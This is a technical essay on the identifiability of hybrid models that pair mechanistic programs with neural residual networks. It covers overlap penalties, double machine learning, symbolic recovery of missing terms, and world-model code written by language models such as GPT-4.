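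The network can overlap with the program even when the library contains the whole system. The paper's example is a system that is the sum of two orthogonal library functions of equal size, so both true coefficients are 1. With a norm penalty of 1 and a coefficient penalty of 0.5, the paper's formula gives coefficients of 0.5. The network learns another 0.25 of each function, and the remaining 0.25 is not fitted.

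Their remedy penalises the overlap between the network and every function in the library. At the same strength it would change nothing in this example, because the network's whole output lies within the library. However, a modeller can make the overlap penalty very strong without suppressing output that the library cannot express. As the penalty grows, the network's share of the two functions approaches zero and the coefficients approach 0.75. Neither part then corrects the missing quarter.

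That may partly explain why the overlap penalty made predictions less accurate under the training conditions in Richter and Kilbertus's experiments. On a simulated pendulum with three forces outside the library, its error in the predicted trajectories was about twelve times as large as the norm penalty's. But it was better at finding the right terms: it left 3.6 terms on average and scored 0.93, where 1 is perfect, while the norm penalty left 6.8 and scored 0.61. Outside the training conditions, the overlap penalty predicted rates of change far better on one test, but on a test of whole trajectories every method had a relative error close to 1, which is no better than always predicting zero. Richter and Kilbertus chose the penalty strengths by prediction error on held-out trajectories, so their method did not need the true terms for tuning.

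### Residuals that lack the program's shape

A projection depends on the data used to compute it. Kuang and Lin instead choose the set of possible residuals in advance, so that the restriction holds for a whole family of inputs. They define two criteria for an input signal, both in terms of averages over a long time:

- **Zeroth-order:** every output the residual can produce is orthogonal to every output the program can produce.
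- **First-order:** every output the residual can produce is orthogonal to the program's sensitivity to θ, at every θ.

If the zeroth-order criterion holds and the program is correct, the best-fitting hybrid has a residual of zero, so the network cannot compensate for a badly chosen θ. If the first-order criterion holds, the θ that fits best in the hybrid is also a best fit for the program alone, at least locally, even when the program is wrong. One can then fit the program, fit the residual to what is left, and stop. If the program varies smoothly with θ, the zeroth-order criterion implies the first-order one, because an average that is zero at every θ also has a derivative of zero.

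A network that can approximate any function fails the zeroth-order criterion, since it can come close to the program's own output, and a nonzero output is never orthogonal to itself. It fails the first-order criterion for the same reason, because it can imitate the sensitivity too. The residual has to be unable to represent something. For the spring on stretches spread evenly between −1 and 1, one suitable set is the multiples of 5x³ − 3x, which are orthogonal to x. The hybrid can then write the force exactly:

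2.3x + 0.1(5x³ − 3x)

If the real force also had a term in x⁵, this residual could not fit it completely.

Kuang and Lin built a less obvious case for a pendulum driven by a motor. The program is the usual approximation for small swings, with an unknown damping ratio. Because this program is linear, its output for a pure sine wave input is a sine wave of the same frequency. They designed a residual whose output for the same input contains only three times that frequency, five times that frequency, and so on. Sine waves of different frequencies are orthogonal over a long time, so both criteria hold for any sine wave input of the chosen strength.

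With moderate driving, the residual reduced the mismatch on new data from 12.5 to 6.3 percent. Re-estimating the damping after adding the residual changed it by only 0.0003, or 0.047 percent, which implies an estimate near 0.64. The simulated pendulum's damping ratio was 0.5, so the estimate was stable but wrong. The running example suggests why. If x is a sine wave of height 1, the missing 0.5x³ equals 0.375 times that wave plus a wave at three times the frequency. The residual can supply only the faster wave, so the program has to account for the rest.

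With strong driving, the mismatch stayed close to 90 percent with or without the residual. Kuang and Lin regard this as a success because a hybrid should not hide that its physics has broken down. But their criteria deliberately give up accuracy, which is a drawback for anyone who needs a forecast. The guarantee is also exact only for pure sine waves, while Kuang and Lin trained and tested the residual on irregular signals.

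### Giving the two parts different inputs

A simpler restriction is to withhold the program's input from the network. Suppose a crop's growth y depends on watering d and warmth z, each measured as a deviation from its average:

y = 2d + 3z,  d = z + v

The farmer waters more in warm weather, and v is the part of the watering that does not depend on warmth. Let z and v vary independently and equally widely. The program is θd, and the network receives only z.

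At any other θ, the network has to make up for (2 − θ)d. It can predict the part that follows the warmth, (2 − θ)z, but not (2 − θ)v. The profile loss is therefore

J(θ) = (2 − θ)² · mean of v²

It has a single minimum at the true value, 2. Fitting the program first, using a norm penalty, or using a projection would each give 3.5, because these methods assign to the program everything that varies with the watering, including part of the effect of warmth. Here the preference for a large program moves θ further from its true value.

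The separation works less well as v gets smaller. If the farmer watered strictly by temperature, v would be zero and the profile loss would be flat. The insulin and carbohydrate data of Zou and colleagues were close to this case. The modeller can measure v by predicting d from z and measuring the part of d left unpredicted.

When we withhold d, we also assume that watering affects growth only in the way the program describes. If too much water harms the crop and the program omits this, the hybrid cannot learn it and its predictions are less accurate. We can test the assumption by training a second hybrid whose network also receives d and checking whether its error on held-out data is lower.

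Partial dependence does not require a network with restricted inputs. The modeller trains a flexible model on both inputs, then sets the watering to a chosen amount for every recorded day and averages the predictions. Repeating this for other amounts gives a curve for watering alone. In the example, its slope is 2 if the flexible model is right. The modeller then fits the program to this curve and trains a residual on the remaining error. Claes and colleagues have used partial dependence to train additive hybrids in this way. However, the averages include cold days with heavy watering, which hardly occur in the records, so the flexible model's predictions for those days may be unreliable. And if the program has the wrong shape, the fit again gives only a closest value, which would be 2.3 for the spring.

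### Predicting the driver as well as the outcome

Even with separate inputs, a network rarely learns its function perfectly, and its errors bias the estimate of θ. If it learns 2.7z instead of 3z, for example, regressing y − 2.7z on d attributes some of the missing 0.3z to watering and gives an estimate of 2.15.

Double machine learning, a method from econometrics, makes θ less sensitive to such mistakes:

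1. Train one network to predict the outcome y from z, and keep its errors.
2. Train another to predict the driver d from z, and keep its errors.
3. Regress the errors in y on the errors in d. The slope is θ.

With perfect networks, the errors are 2v and v, so the slope is 2. Now let both networks fall short by a tenth. The best prediction of y from z is 5z, and the network gives 4.5z. The best prediction of d is z, and the other network gives 0.9z. The errors become 2v + 0.5z and v + 0.1z, and the slope is

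(2 + 0.5 · 0.1)/(1 + 0.1²) = 2.03

The bias is small because it depends on products of the two networks' mistakes. In practice, one trains the networks on some records and computes the errors on others, because the errors would be too small on records that a network had memorised.

Cohrs and colleagues applied the method in 2024 to carbon fluxes, the exchange of carbon dioxide between land and air. Light, warmth and moisture tend to rise and fall together in these data, so a plain fit can easily assign the effect of one to another.

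The slope is a causal effect only under conditions that the data cannot fully confirm. The inputs z must include every common cause of d and y. If nobody had recorded the warmth, the method would return 3.5 with a misleadingly narrow confidence interval. The inputs must also exclude anything that d influences. Adding leaf size to z, for example, would remove any part of the water's effect that works through leaf size. The driver d must vary for reasons unrelated to z, and the errors from the second step show directly whether it does. The effect must also have the form the program assumes. If water helps more on hot days, θ is an average effect weighted most heavily toward the conditions in which watering is hardest to predict.

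Double machine learning does not by itself reduce accuracy, because once it has fixed θ, a network can use any input to learn everything that remains in y − θd.

### Bringing in information about the program itself

All these restrictions are ways to estimate θ from data in which the two parts are already mixed. A few separate measurements of the program's own output can give a better estimate of θ. If an engineer could measure θx on its own at x = 1, with an error of about 0.1 each time, four measurements would determine θ to within about 0.05.

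The modeller can add these measurements to the training loss with almost any weight. If the network is unrestricted, the measurements alone determine θ, as an anchor does, and the predictions are no less accurate. This assumes that θ is the same in both settings, but a spring may behave differently on the bench and inside a hot engine. Several direct measurements at different values of x would at least show whether the program has the right form. If the output cannot be isolated, the modeller can use a calibration set instead. Wehenkel and colleagues, for example, correct imperfect simulators using a small number of real cases with measured parameters.

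Another source of information is a collection of related systems. Imagine many springs that stiffen in the same way but start from different stiffnesses:

yᵢ = θᵢx + g(x)

Suppose the model predicts the force of spring i as θᵢx + g(x), where θᵢ is the spring's stiffness, x is its displacement and g is a residual shared by all the springs. Subtracting one spring's force from another's cancels the residual and leaves (θᵢ − θⱼ)x, so the differences in stiffness are identifiable and the program's straight-line form can be tested. The overall level of stiffness is not identifiable, because adding 1 to every θᵢ and subtracting x from g(x) changes no prediction. Measuring one spring's stiffness directly would fix that level and therefore the stiffness of every other spring.

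Meta-learning trains hybrids on such collections. The model receives a few recordings of one system, infers that system's parameters, and then predicts other recordings of the same system. Only the inferred parameters can account for differences between systems, so the network can supply only what the systems share. This division is meaningful if the process missing from the program is the same in all the systems. However, if stiffer springs also have more friction, the inferred parameter will reflect both stiffness and friction.

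### Letting the data limit the network's size

*Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* restricts the network by keeping it small. The modeller decides where the network goes in the equations, and the method chooses its size. The method considers only networks for which the data contain at least four observations per adjustable parameter, including the program's parameters. It fits each candidate and ranks it on four measures: the prediction error, a score that penalises extra parameters, the largest confidence interval and the median confidence interval. An optional last step deletes weights that are both close to zero and poorly determined, then refits the rest.

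The confidence intervals come from the Fisher information matrix, which summarises how strongly the predictions respond to each parameter at the measured points. If two parameters change the predictions in exactly the same way, the matrix has no inverse, so the method cannot calculate the intervals. Treating the network's weights as parameters too extends this check to the whole hybrid.

In one of the four simulated tests, the program was an SIR epidemic in which the infection rate changed over time, and a network supplied that rate. Only the number of infected people was available for fitting. The method selected a model with 8 adjustable numbers. How well the data determined them depended mostly on the experiments:

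| Data | Largest confidence interval, relative to the estimate |
|---|---|
| One outbreak, 60 measurements | 1,757% |
| One outbreak followed for longer, 80 measurements | 474% |
| Two outbreaks with different starting conditions, 80 measurements in total | 17% |

The same number of measurements, 80, was far more informative when they came from two different outbreaks. A conventional hybrid with 34 adjustable numbers, trained on the two outbreaks, matched the infection curves to within about 1 percent, but its estimate of the infection rate was off by 20 percent, compared with 0.16 percent for the selected model.

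Network size cannot fully explain the difference, because the conventional procedure also tried a network of the selected size and recovered the infection rate much less accurately. One procedure trained with a global search and the other with local gradient steps. In a test on an oscillator, the conventional hybrid had 881 adjustable parameters and the other had 33, yet the conventional one fitted even its own training data much worse. Extra parameters would normally reduce training error, so poor optimisation probably explains much of the gap.

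A small network can still imitate a simple program. Over a short range, a single neuron with an S-shaped response is almost a straight line, which is all it needs to imitate θx. The spring's two-weight network, ax + bx³, and θ have only three adjustable numbers in total, so a dozen measurements would satisfy the rule of four observations for each. But a can offset θ, so the Fisher matrix has no inverse. This calculation shows that a and θ overlap, but does not show which to remove. Removing a gives a stiffness of 2, whereas removing θ leaves a network that predicts just as well without the program.

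## Can the learned residual be turned back into explicit terms?

All of these restrictions leave a network in the finished model. A modeller can instead use the network temporarily, to learn what the program lacks, and then replace it with a formula:

1. Train the hybrid until it fits the data.
2. Run it, and record the network's inputs and outputs at the states it passes through.
3. Search for a short formula that reproduces those outputs.
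4. Add the formula to the program and delete the network.
5. Refit the parameters of the enlarged program to the original data.
6. Test its forecasts on data that played no part in the earlier steps.

Modellers mostly use two kinds of search in step 3. Sparse regression selects terms from a library of candidates, as Richter and Kilbertus did for the program itself. If G lists the network's outputs and L is a table of the candidate terms' values at the same states, it chooses the coefficients c that minimise

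‖G − Lc‖ + λ‖c‖₁

where ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients' absolute sizes. The terms whose coefficients do not shrink to zero make up the formula. Symbolic regression needs no fixed list of terms. It usually relies on a genetic algorithm, which builds formulas from variables, constants and operations, keeps the better ones and varies them. *Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems Learns Reduced-Order Equations for Neural Populations* (2025) recommends the genetic search when the formula has to meet complicated constraints, and sparse regression when an accurate fit takes many data points. An expert or a language model can also propose candidates.

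A search normally yields several formulas, from short and rough to long and accurate, and someone has to choose among them. In each of its lists, *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems* (2026) marks the formula the software scores highest and the one closest in structure to the true equation. Identifying the closest one requires knowing the true equation. The data given to the search came from a trained network, so the listed errors measure how far each formula is from the network's output, not from the truth.

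The spring example shows why step 5 matters. Training with a norm penalty gives θ = 2.3 for stretches between −1 and 1, and the network learns 0.5x³ − 0.3x. If the modeller leaves x out of the library because the program already has a linear term, the best fit to the network's output is only 0.08x³, which a search might well discard as negligible. If the search keeps the x³ term, refitting θ and the coefficient of x³ to the data gives the correct law, 2x + 0.5x³. The penalty had distorted the split between program and network, and refitting corrects it because x and x³ are distinguishable in the data.

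### Predators and prey without their interaction

The best-known example is the predator–prey model of Rackauckas and colleagues. They simulated prey x and predators y with the equations

dx/dt = 1.3x − 0.9xy,  dy/dt = 0.8xy − 1.8y

and withheld both terms in xy, leaving them to the networks. The program had the correct birth rate for the prey, but training had to estimate the predators' death rate m. The data were 61 measurements of the prey but only 6 of the predators, with 1 percent noise.

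Sparse regression on the trained network set every coefficient to zero except those of the quadratic terms. A second regression on those terms gave 0.924 and 0.815 for the two interaction coefficients, which are 2.7 and 1.8 percent too high. Rackauckas and colleagues then refitted the new program and ran it beyond the end of the data. They describe the recovery as full and accurate, and plot the extrapolation beside the true populations without giving a numerical error.

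Small errors in the two recovered coefficients should do little harm to such a forecast. Both coefficients disappear from the equations if prey are measured in units of 1/0.8 and predators in units of 1/0.9, so the coefficients mainly set the sizes of the populations. The timing of the cycles depends mostly on the birth and death rates. For small cycles the period is 2π/√(1.3m), so an error in m would cause a timing error that grows with every cycle. But m is also the parameter that the network could have offset, because the network received y. The regression found no term in y, which suggests that the network had not taken over much of the predators' death rate in this run.

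For comparison, the researchers applied sparse regression directly to the measurements, without a hybrid. This requires rates of change, which they estimated by drawing curves through the six predator measurements. None of the four kinds of curve they tried led to the right predator equation. One produced

dy/dt = −0.77y³ + 0.23y⁴ − 0.02y⁵

in which the prey do not appear at all. The hybrid had an easier task, since its program already contained the linear terms, but making use of such knowledge is the reason for building a hybrid.

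In a separate test, Rackauckas and colleagues recovered the missing terms in only about half of the 498 training runs that finished. They had measured both species 31 times, supplied both linear terms with their correct rates, and trained the hybrid 100 times at each of five noise levels from 0.1 to 5 percent. Most of the failed runs they plotted appeared to fit the data well, so checking the fit would not have revealed that the formula was wrong. They had not tuned the training or cleaned the data, and a more careful procedure might do better.

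*Bayesian Inference for Missing Physics* (2026) filled the same gap by drawing ten plausible formulas instead of choosing one. The product xy appeared often, but the formulas differed in ways that a single one would not show. Some had coefficients near 0.9 and 0.8, while most had no constants at all.

Rackauckas and colleagues also used records of hares and lynx from Hudson Bay between 1900 and 1920, and again obtained terms in xy. They sampled the trained hybrid every half year to get enough points for the regression. The additional points come from the fitted curve, so they add no information about the animals. Nobody knows the true equations for these populations either, so recovering the textbook terms is weaker evidence here than in the simulation.

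### Which model does the formula explain?

If the modeller keeps using the hybrid and publishes the formula as an explanation of it, the explanation is approximate, and someone has to measure its fidelity. The forecasts still depend on the network, which the formula only approximates at the sampled states. The explanation is faithful by construction only if the modeller removes the network and makes the forecasts with the enlarged program alone.

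*Scientific Machine Learning of Chaotic Systems* describes the formula found by symbolic regression as a "sparsifying projection" of what the network learned, and does not claim that the method makes a network interpretable. It then simulates the recovered equations on their own.

The enlarged program is a new model, and the hybrid's accuracy does not carry over to it. It also does not explain the hybrid's earlier predictions, especially after refitting has changed its coefficients.

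The new program can also fail outside the range of the training data. If the missing term is sin x and the library contains only powers of x, the search may return x − x³/6. This differs from sin x by less than 0.01 between 0 and 1, but at x = 4 it gives −6.7 instead of −0.76. Readers may trust the formula outside that range more than a network that fits the data equally well, because a formula looks as if it holds everywhere.

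A good forecast on new data does not establish that the terms are right. *AutoSINDy* (2026), which recovers equations by sparse regression, therefore reports two scores. A trial counts as a success if the recovered model explains more than 99 percent of the variation in a trajectory it has not seen. The other score checks the terms:

correct terms found / (correct terms found + correct terms missed + wrong terms added)

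For the spring, a program with x, x³ and an unnecessary x⁵ would score 2/3 even if its forecasts were nearly perfect. Calculating this score requires the true equation, so only the forecast test is available for real measurements.

### A confounded split gives a wrong formula

Even a perfect search cannot correct a network that has learned the wrong function. In the self-activation loop, the true decay rate is 0.5, but the hybrid fits just as well with a decay rate of 1.5 if the network adds X to the production rate. Symbolic regression might then return exactly what the network learned:

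production = vXⁿ/(Xⁿ + Kⁿ) + X

With the network gone, the new program is faithful and forecasts perfectly, but its decay rate and law of production are wrong. Suppose a drug halves the decay rate when X is 0.3. In the true system, production stays at 0.3 and decay falls from 0.15 to 0.075, so X rises at 0.225. In the recovered program, production is 0.6 and decay falls from 0.45 to 0.225, so X rises at 0.375.

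The terms X and −1.5X add up to −0.5X, which restores the original equation. But the data do not show that −0.5X consists only of decay, so preferring the shorter formula amounts to assuming that there is no extra production.

The assumption may be reasonable. In *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, Loman and Baker acknowledge that restricting the network's function to a set of formulas may make it identifiable, as prescribing the Hill formula did in this loop. But if production actually included a term proportional to X, the same restriction would give a precise but wrong decay rate.

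### How much data does recovery take?

Philipps, Schmid and Hasenauer (2025), in *Current state and open problems in universal differential equations for systems biology*, tested recovery under conditions closer to those of a laboratory. They simulated glycolysis, the breakdown of glucose in cells, with seven equations, then removed the term for the consumption of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, from one of them. The missing term was a constant times the amount of ATP, but the network received all seven quantities, of which only two were measured. They trained the hybrid from 10,000 starting points for each of 20 combinations of noise (5 to 35 percent) and data (8 to 61 measurements of each measured quantity).

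The hybrids chosen by training loss fitted the training data well in every setting, but they forecast accurately only in the easier ones, such as 5 percent noise with 46 or 61 measurements. Good forecasts were more than four times as common with a strong penalty on the network's weights as with none. Even with the penalty, symbolic regression returned functions that did not resemble the true term. Philipps and colleagues suspect this is because the inputs oscillate in similar ways. When several quantities rise and fall together, the data give little reason to prefer a formula in one of them to a formula in another.

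They also worked with real measurements of STAT5, a protein that forms pairs, enters the cell's nucleus and leaves it again. There were 16 time points for each of three measured quantities. A network replaced the rate at which one kind of pair leaves the nucleus, and symbolic regression gave the first of these formulas, where x₆ is the amount of that pair in the nucleus:

recovered: 0.000396x₆ + 0.8
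published model: 0.0617x₆

The search succeeded in picking the right variable out of eight. Philipps and colleagues write that the result deviates from the published term only by a constant, but its coefficient is also about 156 times too small. The constant dominates and implies that pairs keep leaving the nucleus even when none are there. The program's own parameters did not match their published values either.

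*Universal differential equations for quantifying NF-κB—p53 signaling crosstalk* (Kaya, Kodragjini and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a study of how one signalling protein, NF-κB, changes the production of another, p53. The network's only input is the measured level of NF-κB, and its output multiplies each cell's basic production rate. All cells share the same network, but each has its own program parameters.

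In simulations, the number of cells mattered much more than the noise. Results improved most between 16 and 128 cells, and less between 128 and 512. With 128 cells and the highest noise level, the hybrids recovered all four test functions, with median errors between 1 and 30 percent. These errors measure the network's function, not a formula fitted to it. The average error was 0.073 with a simple program for p53 and 0.188 with a more detailed one. Kaya and colleagues attribute the difference to the detailed program's larger number of interactions that can compete with the network.

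They then trained the hybrid on 106 real cells, each measured 200 times. With both programs, the learned function rose with NF-κB, and its shape stayed the same when they left out a fifth of the cells at a time. To get a formula, they averaged the functions from at least eight training runs and gave more weight to the levels of NF-κB where the runs agreed. This was sensible because a formula fitted to a single run would also reflect chance features of that run.

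The function's scale is less certain than its shape. Doubling the network's output and halving every cell's basic production rate leaves their product unchanged, so the production equation alone does not determine the scale. Kaya and colleagues kept the rates within limits based on published values, and any formula for the function depends on those limits.

Kaya's hybrid had one input and many cells that behaved differently, whereas the glycolysis hybrid had seven inputs and one oscillation. The two studies differ in too many other ways to say which of these mattered most.

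### A formula or a plot?

Loman and Baker question whether modellers need a formula. Symbolic regression requires choices, such as which terms to allow and when to drop one, that can affect the result. It also assumes that the true dynamics follow a simple formula. In biology that is often doubtful, since modellers use even the familiar Hill function for convenience, not because they expect it to describe the exact mechanism. If the network stands for a definite process, such as the production of a protein, Loman and Baker propose plotting the function the network has learned instead.

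For a network with one input, this is a strong argument. A sufficiently accurate curve shows everything the network does over the plotted range. A person could read values off it, put them into the program's equations and get the hybrid's forecast. The program and curve together are then a faithful explanation, and the modeller doesn't have to delete the network. But the curve is no less vulnerable to confounding than a formula, so the modeller still has to compare many fits.

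Plots become impractical as the number of inputs grows. When the infection rate in their epidemic model depended on two quantities, Loman and Baker left out the comparison of learned functions because they could not plot it legibly. They say their method applies mainly to functions of one input. The glycolysis network has seven inputs. One could plot its output against two of them at a time, but there are 21 such pairs, and each plot changes with the values chosen for the other five. Many combinations of input values would never occur in a cell.

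A short formula can express in one line how seven quantities interact, and it can show that most of them are irrelevant, as the search did for STAT5. But Philipps and colleagues could not find the right formula for the glycolysis network, which was also too complicated to plot. Modellers can avoid both difficulties if they know enough to give the network only one or two inputs from the start.

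## What changes when the program is written by a language model?

In the hybrids so far, people chose the program, or at least the building blocks from which a search assembled it. A language model, a neural network trained on text, can now write the program. It usually does this in a loop. The model writes code that predicts what an environment will do next, a computer compares the predictions with recorded observations, and the model revises the code based on the predictions that were wrong.

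*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of this work, distinguishes the language model, which writes the code, from the code, which makes the predictions. Once the code is finished, the language model takes no part in a forecast. Code that runs alone is therefore, by construction, a faithful explanation of its own predictions, whoever wrote it, but it may still describe the world incorrectly.

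### Repair driven by wrong predictions

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, built an agent that learns simple games in this way. Each state of a game is a list of objects with names, positions and properties, such as whether a door is locked. The program is a Python function that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. A second function returns the reward. Together, the functions have to meet two requirements:

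- They reproduce every recorded step exactly.
- They imply that some sequence of actions reaches the goal.

The second requirement, which Tang and colleagues call optimism, matters most before the agent has earned any reward, when many programs fit the records. The agent adopts a program under which the goal is reachable, uses it to plan a route, and tries the route. If the plan fails, the program has mispredicted at least one step. GPT-4 then uses mispredicted steps to debug the program.

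In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, the agent built its program from the first 50 actions. Methods that used only neural networks needed more than a million steps to learn to solve levels with two boxes. A language model that chose each move directly solved only 15 percent of the basic levels. GPT-4's training data almost certainly included Sokoban, so Tang and colleagues added pairs of teleportation gates that stop working when a box blocks them, and the agent learned this rule too. In a simulated household, its program grew to more than 250 lines, and later corrections added details such as the rule that the agent can't take things out of a closed container.

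Tang and colleagues also prove a limit on how long the learning can take. Let D be the number of actions on the shortest route between the two states that are furthest apart. Let K be the size of the largest set of records in which every record is independent of the rest, meaning that some candidate program explains all the others but not that one. The agent then reaches the goal within

D × (K + 1)

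actions. Each failed plan costs at most D actions and produces a new independent counterexample, and there can be at most K of these. With D = 20 and K = 10, the limit is 220 actions. The proof assumes that the true rules are among the programs the agent could write.

### When the code has no term for something

The outcome depends on whether the state includes what the program leaves out. It includes teleportation gates, as objects with positions. If the code has no rule for them, it makes a wrong prediction, the comparison reveals the error, and GPT-4 can add the rule.

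Rewriting the code does not help if the state omits something that affects the outcome. Suppose a door opens only while a switch is on, but the state's list of objects does not include the switch. The records will show the same state and action with two different results, and no deterministic program can reproduce both. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs symbolic, discrete states, and suggest that programs with neural parts might better handle missing or badly chosen symbols.

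*Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) added a layer of general concepts, such as "move to", above the Python code. Its agent, TheoryCoder, first plans with these concepts, then uses the code to find the individual moves. If a plan fails, the agent tries an exploratory step, labels the records with the concept it was testing, and sends them to a language model. The label indicates which part of the code to change. On difficult grid games, including one where players change the rules by pushing words around, TheoryCoder succeeded more often than language models that planned directly, and learned from less experience.

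However, the agent starts with its general concepts already in place. Python can express almost any rule about single moves, but the agent would still have trouble with a situation that none of its concepts describes. Ahmed and colleagues concede that researchers usually design the range of possible theories by hand for each domain, and that their own work does not remove this problem.

Testing the code matters because reading it is unreliable. In *TEXT2WORLD*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 16 language models to write formal rules for 101 planning problems described in words. Without error correction, even the best model scored below 60 percent both on preconditions (what must hold before an action) and on effects. Most of the errors were omissions. When a language model looked for errors in such rules, its verdicts barely agreed with those of human annotators (Cohen's kappa was 0.10,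 where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). Newer language models may well do better, but a test against observations does not depend on their judgement.

### Programs and networks written together

Holt, Liu and van der Schaar (2024), in *Automatically Learning Hybrid Digital Twins of Dynamical Systems*, had a language model design whole hybrids. Their method works in rounds:

1. A person describes the system and its variables, and supplies a template for the code.
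2. GPT-4 writes differential equations, to which it may add a neural network.
3. Gradient descent fits the equations' parameters and the network's weights together.
4. A computer measures the hybrid's error on validation data, in total and for each variable.
5. GPT-4 reads the best models so far, with their errors and fitted parameters, and writes suggestions for the next round.

The prompt asks for only equations at first, and for a network only when the equations have stopped improving. Fitting minimises the mean squared error and does not penalise the network.

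Three of the six tasks used a simulated lung tumour, each under a different treatment plan. The other three used a simulated COVID-19 epidemic, a plankton community, and historical records of hares and lynx. The table gives the mean squared error on test data, averaged over ten runs. The transformer is a neural network with no equations.

| Task | Equations only | Equations and network | Transformer |
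|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, untreated | 59.4 | 4.41 | 7.48 |
| Tumour, chemotherapy | 4.8 | 0.089 | 0.348 |
| Tumour, chemotherapy and radiotherapy | 2.42 | 0.131 | 0.216 |
| Hares and lynx | 337 | 291 | 716 |
| Plankton | 0.00011 | 0.0000025 | 0.000037 |
| COVID-19 | 5.92 | 1.72 | 0.309 |

The hybrids had the lowest error on five of the six tasks, though the runs varied so much that not every difference is reliable. They also did better than APHYNITY, the penalised hybrid of Yin and colleagues, which Holt and colleagues supplied with textbook equations. That comparison may not be good evidence about the penalty, because APHYNITY's training probably went wrong on the epidemic task, where its error was 88.8, compared with 7.88 for the textbook equations without a network.

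The network's share can't be read from the first two columns, because the equations-only models came from separate searches in which GPT-4 wrote different equations. Holt and colleagues chose to add the two parts partly because this makes each part's contribution easy to separate, but they do not report the separate contributions. No published study appears to measure how much of a prediction comes from the code and how much from the network when a language model wrote the code.

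Two of Holt and colleagues' experiments suggest that the equations contributed. In the first, they trained models on tumours that started at up to 574 cm³ and tested them on tumours that started at 804 cm³ or more. The hybrid's error on the larger tumours was about ten times its error on familiar sizes, while the error of a neural ordinary differential equation rose to about 150 times its own. In the second, they told GPT-4 in words that a lockdown had begun in the simulated epidemic. GPT-4 lowered the contact rate in the hybrid's equations by about 70 percent, close to the true reduction of about 75 percent, and they report that the adjusted hybrid matched the new course of the epidemic. If the neural network had been modelling the spread of infection instead of the equations, changing the contact rate would have had little effect. But the lockdown test is a single case, and the paper gives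 no numerical error for it.

In a later system, *Code World Model* (2026), code written by an agent tracks what happens in a virtual world, and a learned video model turns that world's state into images. The network therefore transforms the program's output instead of adding to it. To check that the images depend on the code, one could remove a wall in the code and see whether it disappears from the picture.

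### A decay equation that runs backwards

Holt and colleagues printed the fitted values from one run on the tumour with both treatments. The data came from a simulator with known equations, so one can check these values. In the simulator, the drug concentration c falls at the rate 0.5c per day. In the fifth round, the hybrid's program had this equation instead:

dc/dt = dose − (−0.0288 + 0.00033V) · c^1.5

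V is the tumour's volume in cm³, and a comment in the code labels the first number in the brackets the base decay rate. For tumours smaller than about 87 cm³, the whole bracket is negative, so the drug increases by itself. The table shows the daily change when c is 5 and the patient receives no new dose. The last column is the difference between the simulator and the program, not a published output of the network.

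| Tumour volume (cm³) | Simulator | Program | Left for the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −2.5 | +0.14 | −2.64 |
| 500 | −2.5 | −1.52 | −0.98 |
| 1,000 | −2.5 | −3.37 | +0.87 |

The hybrid's mean squared error for the drug was only 0.016, so the network must have supplied roughly these amounts wherever there were data. In small tumours it supplied all of the drug's decay, and in very large ones it cancelled part of the program's decay. A doctor who read the equation would misunderstand both the drug and how the hybrid predicts it. The final program in the paper still has the power of 1.5 and the dependence on tumour volume, although the single term −0.5c would have been exact.

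The program also contains terms for resistance to treatment and for interaction between the two therapies, neither of which is in the simulator. By the fifth round, the equations had 11 parameters, compared with about six in the simulator. All the additions have sensible medical names, which makes the program plausible but is not evidence that it is true.

In this run, GPT-4 added the network in the fourth round, although the error of the equations alone had just fallen from 4.23 to 2.90. This was contrary to the prompt, because the equations were still improving. The written suggestions can catch some mistakes of this kind. In a run on plankton, GPT-4 noted that the prey's fitted growth rate was negative and recommended keeping it positive. But a rule about signs would not detect a value that is positive but wrong, and that a network offsets.

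### A search with nothing to guide it

When a person fixes the form of the program, a flat profile loss leaves its parameters undetermined. When a language model also searches for the form, the equations themselves may be undetermined. No experiment has tested this directly, but it follows from the same reasoning. In the running example, where y = 2x + 0.5x³ and x lies between −1 and 1, a language model might propose any of these programs:

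| Candidate program | Score with an unrestricted network | Best score of the program alone |
|---|---|---|
| θx² | 1 | 0 |
| θx³ | 1 | 0.88 |
| θx | 1 | 0.997 |
| θx + κx³ | 1 | 1 |

If the network could compensate for any program's errors, ranking hybrids would give no basis for preferring the last candidate to the first. Real networks are limited, so some programs will score better than others, but the best score may go to the program whose errors the network can most easily correct. In the river experiments, the single-bucket model did better than the standard model once both had networks.

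A language model can also write code that is as flexible as a neural network. With enough special cases ("at this position, with this action, return that result"), a program would reproduce any set of consistent records and pass WorldCoder's exact comparison. Such a program is faithful but explains little. Testing it on new levels of the game would reveal this, because the special cases would not apply there.

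### Counterexamples that the residual absorbs

A language model repairs its program using the program's wrong predictions, but a residual network can correct those predictions before the language model sees them. Suppose WorldCoder's program contains the ordinary rules of Sokoban, and the game also has a teleportation gate at column 2, row 3. The player steps onto the gate and lands at column 7, row 5, while the program predicts column 2, row 3. Without a residual network, GPT-4 receives this step as a counterexample. If a network has learned to shift the player by five columns and two rows at that spot, the hybrid predicts the step correctly and GPT-4 receives no counterexample. The code still has no rule for gates, and the hybrid will be wrong again on a level where the gate is elsewhere.

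WorldCoder requests a new program only if the current one mispredicts a recorded step or contains no route to the goal. If a sufficiently flexible residual were added, the first condition would stop triggering repairs once the network had learned the records. The proof that learning ends within D × (K + 1) actions also relies on steps that the program mispredicts.

The tumour run is consistent with this argument. The error for the drug was 0.448 in the third round, without a network, and 0.020 in the fourth, with one. The error for the tumour in the fourth round was 2.49, so feedback based on these errors would direct attention to the tumour. The drug equation remained wrong, but one run cannot show that the network was the reason.

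A simple way to keep the program's errors visible is to score and repair each candidate with the residual switched off, and train the network only after the search for a program has ended. The network could still improve the final forecasts. Nobody seems to have tried this on code from a language model. Fitting an incomplete program to whole trajectories can distort its parameters badly, as happened with the diffusion coefficients in Yin and colleagues' work, so it would be better to score one step at a time. With noisy measurements every prediction is slightly wrong, so the modeller must decide how large an error counts as a counterexample. Alternatively, one could leave a penalised network in place and send the language model the cases in which the network's output is largest.

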